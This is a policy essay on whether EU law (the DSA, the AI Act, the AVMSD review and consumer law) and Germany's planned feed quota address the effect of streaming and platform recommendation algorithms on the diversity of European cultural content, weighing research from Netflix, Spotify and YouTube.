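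Under Article 34, these largest platforms must assess the systemic risks of their services at least once a year, including the effects of their recommendation systems. The article lists media freedom and pluralism among the rights at stake, but not cultural or linguistic diversity. A regulator might include diversity under the general reference to fundamental rights, since the EU's Charter requires respect for it, but the platforms have no explicit duty to check whether Estonian or Portuguese works are becoming harder to find. Article 37 requires yearly independent audits, which partly address Verheyen's complaint about secrecy.

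None of these rules covers Netflix's film and series recommendations. The DSA defines an online platform as a service that stores information at its users' request and makes it public. YouTube does this with the videos people upload. Netflix licenses or produces the titles it chooses to offer, so it is not a platform in this sense, however many subscribers it has. The regulation also defines a recommender system as one used by an online platform. Music services that license their catalogues from record companies are largely in the same position as Netflix, except for any parts where users publish their own material.

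In her 2021 article, Verheyen singled out streaming portals as the place where recommendations threaten diversity, but the law she was writing about did not cover the subscription services.

| Demand in 2021 | Very large platforms for users' uploads, such as YouTube | Subscription video services, such as Netflix |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the main ranking criteria | Required by DSA Article 27 | Not required by the DSA |
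| Let users refuse personalised recommendations | Required by DSA Article 38 | Not required by the DSA |
| Allow independent audits | Required by DSA Article 37 | Not required by the DSA |
| Do not limit suggestions to popular works | No such rule | No such rule |
| Make European works prominent | No such duty in the AVMSD | Required by AVMSD Article 13, with no minimum share of recommendations |

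The DSA's duty to explain rankings therefore applies to platforms that don't have to promote European works, but not to the services that have duties towards those works. Data protection law applies to Netflix, but it protects individuals' personal data and sets no standard for what a catalogue's front page should show.

The Commission also still prefers to rely on transparency. In Agora's *Charting a path through the digital world*, an interviewer asked Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for digital policy, whether the EU should force social media companies to switch off recommendation algorithms. She did not answer directly and pointed to the DSA's duty to inform users. The Commission has begun enforcing the DSA, and in December 2025 it fined X €120 million over its verification badges, advertising archive and researchers' access to data, not its recommendations.

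### The AI Act and music streaming

Kammerevert's request for general AI rules, supplemented by rules for particular sectors, was only partly met. The AI Act of 2024 counts software that produces recommendations as AI, but it does not put ordinary recommendation of films, music or news in its high-risk category, which carries the strictest duties. In 2023 Parliament proposed that this category include the systems that very large social media platforms use to recommend user-generated content. Negotiators dropped the proposal, which would not have covered Netflix. The Act bans some harmful manipulation, but filling a home screen with blockbusters falls far short of what it prohibits.

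Parliament returned to music in January 2024, with a resolution that Ibán García del Blanco drafted for the committee Verheyen then chaired. Members voted 532 to 61, with 33 abstentions, to ask for an EU law that would make streaming services' algorithms transparent and European music visible. They also wanted an indicator of the diversity of genres and languages on offer, similar to the one Verheyen and Tomasz Frankowski had proposed in 2020. Like the 2021 text, this was an own-initiative resolution and created no duties for Spotify or its competitors.

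### The AVMSD review

The review of the AVMSD is the most obvious chance to change the rules for subscription video services. According to Inside Global Tech, the directive requires the Commission to present an evaluation by 19 December 2026, with proposals for changes "where appropriate". Reed Smith's *European Commission launches public consultation* (2026) describes the consultation that opened in February. The Commission's priorities included simpler advertising rules, fairer competition between old and new media, the protection of minors and prominence.

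Article 13 of the directive covers the prominence of European works in on-demand catalogues, while Article 7a lets member states give prominence to services of general interest, such as public broadcasters. A stronger Article 7a could put a broadcaster's app at the top of a television's menu without changing Netflix's recommendations.

Member states want the reform to deal with influencers, disinformation and the growing use of AI, according to heise online's *To protect minors & diversity*. In *Reform of AVMSD*, a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, Ledger (2026) discusses another gap, the lack of coherent rules for EU-wide platforms that provide access to media content. TikTok and the broadcaster MediaForEurope were among the CERRE members that supported the project.

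Satellifacts reported on 23 November that the revision had been postponed to early 2027. This need not breach the December deadline, which applies to the evaluation. In her statements on the EMFA and its enforcement, Verheyen does not discuss what the revision should contain. Her recent criticism of costly new requirements suggests that she might be cautious about detailed rules for ranking, though she has not applied that criticism to the AVMSD.

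Consumer law is another possible route. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) describes a bill that the Commission published on 11 November, partly in response to concerns about addictive design and personalisation. Consumer law generally applies to any business that sells to consumers, so a bill of this kind could cover subscription services that the DSA leaves out. However, it aims to ensure fair treatment of customers, and a service can treat its customers fairly while recommending hardly any European films. Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions on the bill.

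## Do recommendations reduce diversity, and would her remedies help?

In 2021 Verheyen claimed, without giving evidence, that personalised ranking hides less popular works. Netflix has argued that it does the opposite. Any further rule on recommendations, whether in the AVMSD or in consumer law, would rest on Verheyen's claim. Many media researchers doubt that filter bubbles are common. Supporters of binding duties think disclosure alone will change little.

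### Three rival positions

Two Netflix executives, Carlos Gomez-Uribe and Neil Hunt, made the case for personalisation in *The Netflix Recommender System* (2015). They estimated that recommendations influenced about 80% of the hours people streamed, with search accounting for the rest. A broadcaster needs programmes with large audiences because it has one schedule for everybody. A streaming service with millions of different home screens can carry a film that only a few thousand people want, provided its software identifies those people.

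They supported this with a measure they called effective catalogue size. It ranks titles from most to least watched and uses each title's share of viewing, p:

effective size = 2 × (1 × p₁ + 2 × p₂ + … + N × p_N) − 1

Effective catalogue size measures how evenly viewing is spread across titles, from 1 if everyone watches the same title to N if viewing is spread evenly over N titles. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt compared the top of each member's personalised ranking with an equally long list of the most popular titles. At the median rank of the titles members played, the effective catalogue was about four times as large with personalisation.

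That is a good argument against replacing personal suggestions with a common list of hits. It is weaker evidence about European works, because the measure ignores origin and language and could quadruple even if people watched only American titles. The two executives also did not compare their system with one designed to promote variety. They valued personalisation at more than $1 billion a year, largely because it kept subscribers from cancelling, which explains why a company would regard ranking as its own commercial decision.

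The evidence against filter bubbles comes mainly from research on news. *Echo chambers, filter bubbles, and polarisation* (2022), a literature review by Amy Ross Arguedas and colleagues for the Reuters Institute in Oxford, found no support for the filter bubble hypothesis. People who get news through search engines and social media generally come across more sources than people who don't. Partisan echo chambers exist, but the review found that only about 6% to 8% of the British public are in them, mostly because of their own choices. These findings contradict Parliament's unqualified statement in 2021 that filter bubbles are restricting diversity of opinion. They don't show whether Netflix recommends many films from one European country to viewers in another.

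Supporters of binding duties base their case on the scarcity of attention. Germany's states, which are responsible for media law, argue that feeds favour "especially lurid or emotional" content and push out journalism, according to Menschen Machen Medien's *Neue Regeln für große Plattformen*, an article in a trade union magazine. The states want platforms to reserve places for journalism and to stop penalising posts that link to it. Save Social, a German campaign, wants the protection for links to cover cultural workers, clubs and private individuals too. The same reasoning applies to films. If companies fill a limited number of places on the screen for profit, telling users how the ranking works does not free any places.

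A study for the European Commission gives this side some support. Clarke, Vroonhof and colleagues (2026), in *Study on the discoverability of diverse European cultural content*, conclude that availability is no longer enough and that what matters is whether people encounter varied works. They recommend "exploring" ways to make European works prominent, which is much weaker than recommending a quota. The journalist Isabelle Szczepanski (2026), in *Discoverability*, warned that even with this approach Europe risks regulating citizens' cultural choices, and observed that its institutions lack reliable data.

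### Do recommendations narrow what people consume?

The clearest evidence comes from an experiment on Spotify. David Holtz and colleagues, some of them Spotify employees, reported it in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020). They randomly divided about 850,000 subscribers in 17 countries into two groups. One group received podcast recommendations based on their music listening, and the other was recommended podcasts popular with people of similar age and gender.

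Personalisation increased podcast listening by about 29%. It reduced the variety that the average person listened to by 11.5%, but increased the variety across all listeners by 6%, because people's listening differed more from one person to another.

Because users were assigned to the groups at random, personalisation must have caused the difference. The fall in individual variety supports Verheyen's warning in May 2021 about narrower choices. But the result counts against her complaint that services suggest only the most popular works, because the unpersonalised list was the one that concentrated listening. Both groups received recommendations, so the experiment cannot show what people would have chosen without any, and findings about podcasts on a music service may not apply to films.

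Ashton Anderson and colleagues studied music listening in *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify* (2020), using data on more than 100 million users. Listening that came from recommendations was less varied than listening people initiated themselves. Users who broadened their listening over time did so by relying less on the algorithm. The study did not assign users to either kind of listening, so recommendations may not have caused the difference. People who want something new may be more inclined to search for it.

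Two studies of political videos found weaker effects than the filter bubble theory predicts. For *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2024), Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues built automated YouTube accounts that replayed the histories of real users and then followed only the platform's recommendations. They report that these accounts ended up with less partisan videos than those users went on to watch, and that the gap was largest for the heaviest consumers of partisan material.

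In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), Naijia Liu and colleagues tested people's opinions instead. They recruited nearly 9,000 people for four experiments on a purpose-built site that resembled YouTube, where some participants saw balanced recommendations and others saw slanted ones. Even heavy slanting had little effect on their policy views. The exposure was short, so years of it might have a larger effect. Opinions are also only part of what concerned Verheyen, since a person's feed can become monotonous without changing her views.

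On this evidence, recommendations can narrow an individual's consumption somewhat, but "filter bubble" overstates the effect, at least for political video. For films and series, a convincing test would randomly assign subscribers to personalised rows, a popularity list or a ranking designed for variety. It would then track the origin, language and popularity of what they watched for a year or more. Streaming companies could run this test, since they routinely try ranking changes on randomly chosen subscribers, and they already hold the data from earlier tests.

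### Are European works seen less than their numbers would suggest?

Answering this requires three figures for each service and country: the European share of the catalogue, of placements on people's screens, and of viewing. If European films make up 30% of the catalogue, 30% of placements and 10% of viewing, viewers are passing them over. If they also make up only 10% of placements, the ranking may be responsible for the low viewing.

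Clarke and colleagues provide the most recent European figures, but their remit covered only music and books, not the audiovisual sector on which Verheyen based most of her argument. In the national streaming charts they examined, 38% of songs were European. Domestic songs made up 24%, and songs from the other 26 EU countries combined made up 14%.

The problem for music is thus mostly that too little of it crosses borders. Slovak listeners may hear plenty of Slovak music but almost nothing from Slovenia. Books show a similar pattern. EU titles typically account for less than 10% of the most popular books on platforms aimed at a global audience, while national titles do much better on local platforms. But about three-quarters of book sales are still in physical shops, so recommendation systems can't explain much of what Europeans read.

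Charts record what people played, which also reflects the influence of radio, advertising, language and friends. In Clarke and colleagues' survey, 89% called streaming services important for discovering music, and 85% said the same of friends and family. The researchers found that streaming algorithms often reinforce popularity and favour American and English-language music. They also found signs that the algorithms can pick up a taste for national music in listeners who already play some, in which case feedback helps local artists.

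The survey also found that 62% of users felt algorithms helped them discover new music, while far fewer reported hearing more national, EU or non-English work as a result. Users can therefore value a system for helping them discover new music even if most of that music is in English. With just over 400 respondents across Europe, the survey is too small to compare countries, and people may not remember how they came across a song.

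Some tracks also go unheard because there are so many. Of the 184 million available in 2023, nearly 80 million had fewer than ten streams. No ranking could give each of them a real audience, and many would not deserve one. So the number of unheard European tracks is, by itself, weak evidence of unfair treatment.

Netflix has published some of the relevant data for video since December 2023 in *What We Watched*, a regular report of worldwide hours viewed for every title above a threshold. In the first edition, Netflix put non-English titles at 30% of all viewing. That is more than Verheyen's account of hidden works might suggest, although the worldwide total includes Koreans watching Korean series and Spaniards watching Spanish ones. The report leaves out Netflix's figures for how often each title appeared on a home screen, which are needed to compare availability with exposure.

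Music has the same gap. ECSA's *Discoverability of Diverse European Cultural Content in the Digital Environment* (2026), a set of slides presenting the study to composers and songwriters, lists platform data, automated access and audit tools among the needs of creators and researchers. The DSA lets approved researchers request data from very large platforms to study systemic risks. This could help with YouTube but not with Netflix.

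### One home screen, four scores

Even with complete data, people could disagree about what to count. In an invented example, a home screen has 20 titles: 11 American, 7 British, 1 French and 1 Korean, each in its country's main language. Seventeen of the 20 are among the service's 100 most-watched titles.

| Indicator | Titles | Share |
|---|---|---|
| European works as the AVMSD defines them | 8 of 20 | 40% |
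| Works from EU member states | 1 of 20 | 5% |
| Works in a language other than English | 2 of 20 | 10% |
| Works outside the 100 most-watched | 3 of 20 | 15% |

British productions can still count as European works under the AVMSD because the United Kingdom belongs to a Council of Europe convention on television. By the first indicator, this screen is therefore comfortably above the 30% that the directive requires for catalogues. If only EU countries count, as in the chart figures from Clarke and colleagues, the same screen scores 5%.

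A more general index still requires that choice. One common measure, the effective number of categories, is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares. For countries, the sum is 0.55² + 0.35² + 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.43, which gives about 2.3 effective countries. For languages, it is 0.9² + 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.815, which gives about 1.2 effective languages. A company that had to improve its country score could replace some American hits with British ones and leave its language score unchanged.

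This matters for the diversity indicators that Verheyen and Frankowski wanted for music. An indicator based only on European origin would reward a service for playing more domestic hits. One that separated domestic from other European songs would show how little songs circulate across borders. Lawmakers have to decide which they want to measure. They would then need accurate labels for language and origin, which come mainly from record companies, distributors and producers. ECSA warns in its slides that songs with incomplete labels can be assigned to the wrong country or language, which particularly disadvantages smaller artists.

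### Which remedies change what people see?

Of her remedies, disclosure has the least evidence that it would change what people see. Under the DSA, platforms can put their explanations in their terms of service, which people seldom read. Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch tested this in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2020) with 543 students who believed they were joining a new social network. They found that 74% skipped the privacy policy altogether, and that the students spent an average of 51 seconds on terms of service that would have taken at least 15 minutes to read. A short label next to a film would probably be read by more people.

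An opt-out can considerably change what its users see, though not necessarily for the better. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Andrew Guess and colleagues moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election. Those users spent much less time on the platforms. On Facebook, they saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but also more from sources with politically mixed audiences. Their attitudes barely changed. Meta's emergency measures during the election affected the ordinary feed, which complicates the comparison.

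The researchers assigned the feed, so their results do not show how many people would choose it. The drop in use suggests that many would not stay with it. Clarke and colleagues also describe users as relying on default recommendations and knowing little about how they work. The platforms' records of account settings would show how many people switch personalisation off, for how long, and what they watch meanwhile.

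Diversity-aware ranking orders recommendations by diversity as well as predicted interest. Andrés Ferraro, Xavier Serra and Christine Bauer (2021) tested a simple version in *Break the Loop*, a study of gender in music recommendations. With a common form of collaborative filtering, the first track by a woman appeared on average in sixth or seventh place, while one by a man usually came first. The researchers moved male artists down a few places and simulated repeated rounds of listening and retraining. Over time the software itself began to rank women higher, because the simulated listeners had played more of their music.

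The same method could help little-watched Estonian films, and a temporary adjustment might have lasting effects. But simulated listeners accept recommendations more readily than real ones, who may skip what they don't like. Only a trial with real subscribers would show how much their satisfaction falls for each additional European title they watch.

Firmer evidence supports the basic mechanism behind required prominence. In *Platforms, Promotion, and Product Discovery* (2018), Luis Aguiar and Joel Waldfogel compared streams just before and after songs joined or left Spotify's main playlists. A place on *Today's Top Hits*, then the most popular playlist, added almost 20 million streams. Good placement can therefore create demand as well as reflect it. However, the songs on that list were already promising, and the playlist had more than 18 million followers. A "European cinema" section that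 few people open would have a much smaller effect, so the effect of a prominence duty depends heavily on where the service puts the works.

### Germany's plan for personal feeds

Germany's states are now considering a rule on what platforms recommend in their feeds. The Rundfunkkommission (2025), through which the states coordinate media policy, agreed to make media content easier to find. A draft treaty that went out for consultation in 2026 would apply this to services such as Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and Google Discover. Menschen Machen Medien reports that at least one in five recommendations would have to come from providers with "public value" status, though the states have not settled the exact quota.

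Providers apply for the status to the regional media authorities, which look at investment in news, documentaries, regional information, editorial staff and accessibility. Public broadcasters would qualify automatically. The private channels RTL and Sat.1 would too, because the law obliges them to carry regional programmes. The states have not yet agreed whether online newspapers that accept the German Press Council's code should also qualify. Platforms would still choose the individual items, and users could turn the scheme off.

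Henrik Alexandersson, a blogger for a Swedish internet freedom group, considers this an intrusion by the state. In *Skall staten bestämma vad som visas i sociala medier?*, Alexandersson (2026) argues that nobody can judge objectively which information is suitable, and that the word "value" invites political judgements. He cites Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the freedom to receive information without interference by public authorities.

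The German system has some protection against that. Under the existing rules for connected televisions, a joint commission of the media authorities awards the status. The European Audiovisual Observatory describes this as part of a system that separates the state from the media. The media lawyer Jan Christopher Kalbhenn told Menschen Machen Medien that the draft's criteria are quantitative and contain no political assessment, so a right-wing outlet could qualify. Article 10 also allows restrictions that are necessary in a democratic society, and the European Court of Human Rights has held that states must actively secure pluralism in broadcasting.

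Alexandersson's objection still has merit. Lawmakers would decide which kinds of organisation get a fifth of the feed, although no minister would pick individual videos, and they have given public broadcasters automatic places on the list. Jörg Frederik Ferreau, another media lawyer, supports political neutrality but finds these automatic places legally doubtful. He argues that a public channel specialising in entertainment does not necessarily meet the criteria, and that favouring it could breach the constitutional principle of equal treatment. He would have the authorities examine each case. Criteria based on investment may also favour large newsrooms over small ones, whatever their politics.

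The legal basis is also uncertain. In its *Stellungnahme zu den Eckpunkten des Digitale Medien-Staatsvertrags (Teil 2)* (2026), the German digital industry association BVDW accepted the idea of public value but wanted a short, clearly defined list. Writing before the feed quota appeared, it argued that online services are in principle subject only to the law of the EU country where they are based. A legal opinion published by die medienanstalten, the media authorities, concludes that measures to protect pluralism fall outside that principle. The authorities would administer the scheme, so they are no more neutral than the industry.

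The plan is stronger than what Verheyen proposed because it sets a minimum inside personalised recommendations, which Article 13 of the AVMSD does not. It is also narrower, because it would help German journalism on social media but not a Portuguese film on Netflix. Nor does a quota on recommendations guarantee the same share of attention. If someone spends 10 seconds on each public-value item and 30 on everything else, a 20% quota produces less than 8% of viewing time.

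Kalbhenn wants the states to try the idea out. A trial could introduce the quota for randomly chosen users first, compare what they watch with what other users watch, and measure how many turn the quota off and which outlets gain. The platforms would hold all of this data, so the treaty would have to require them to share it.
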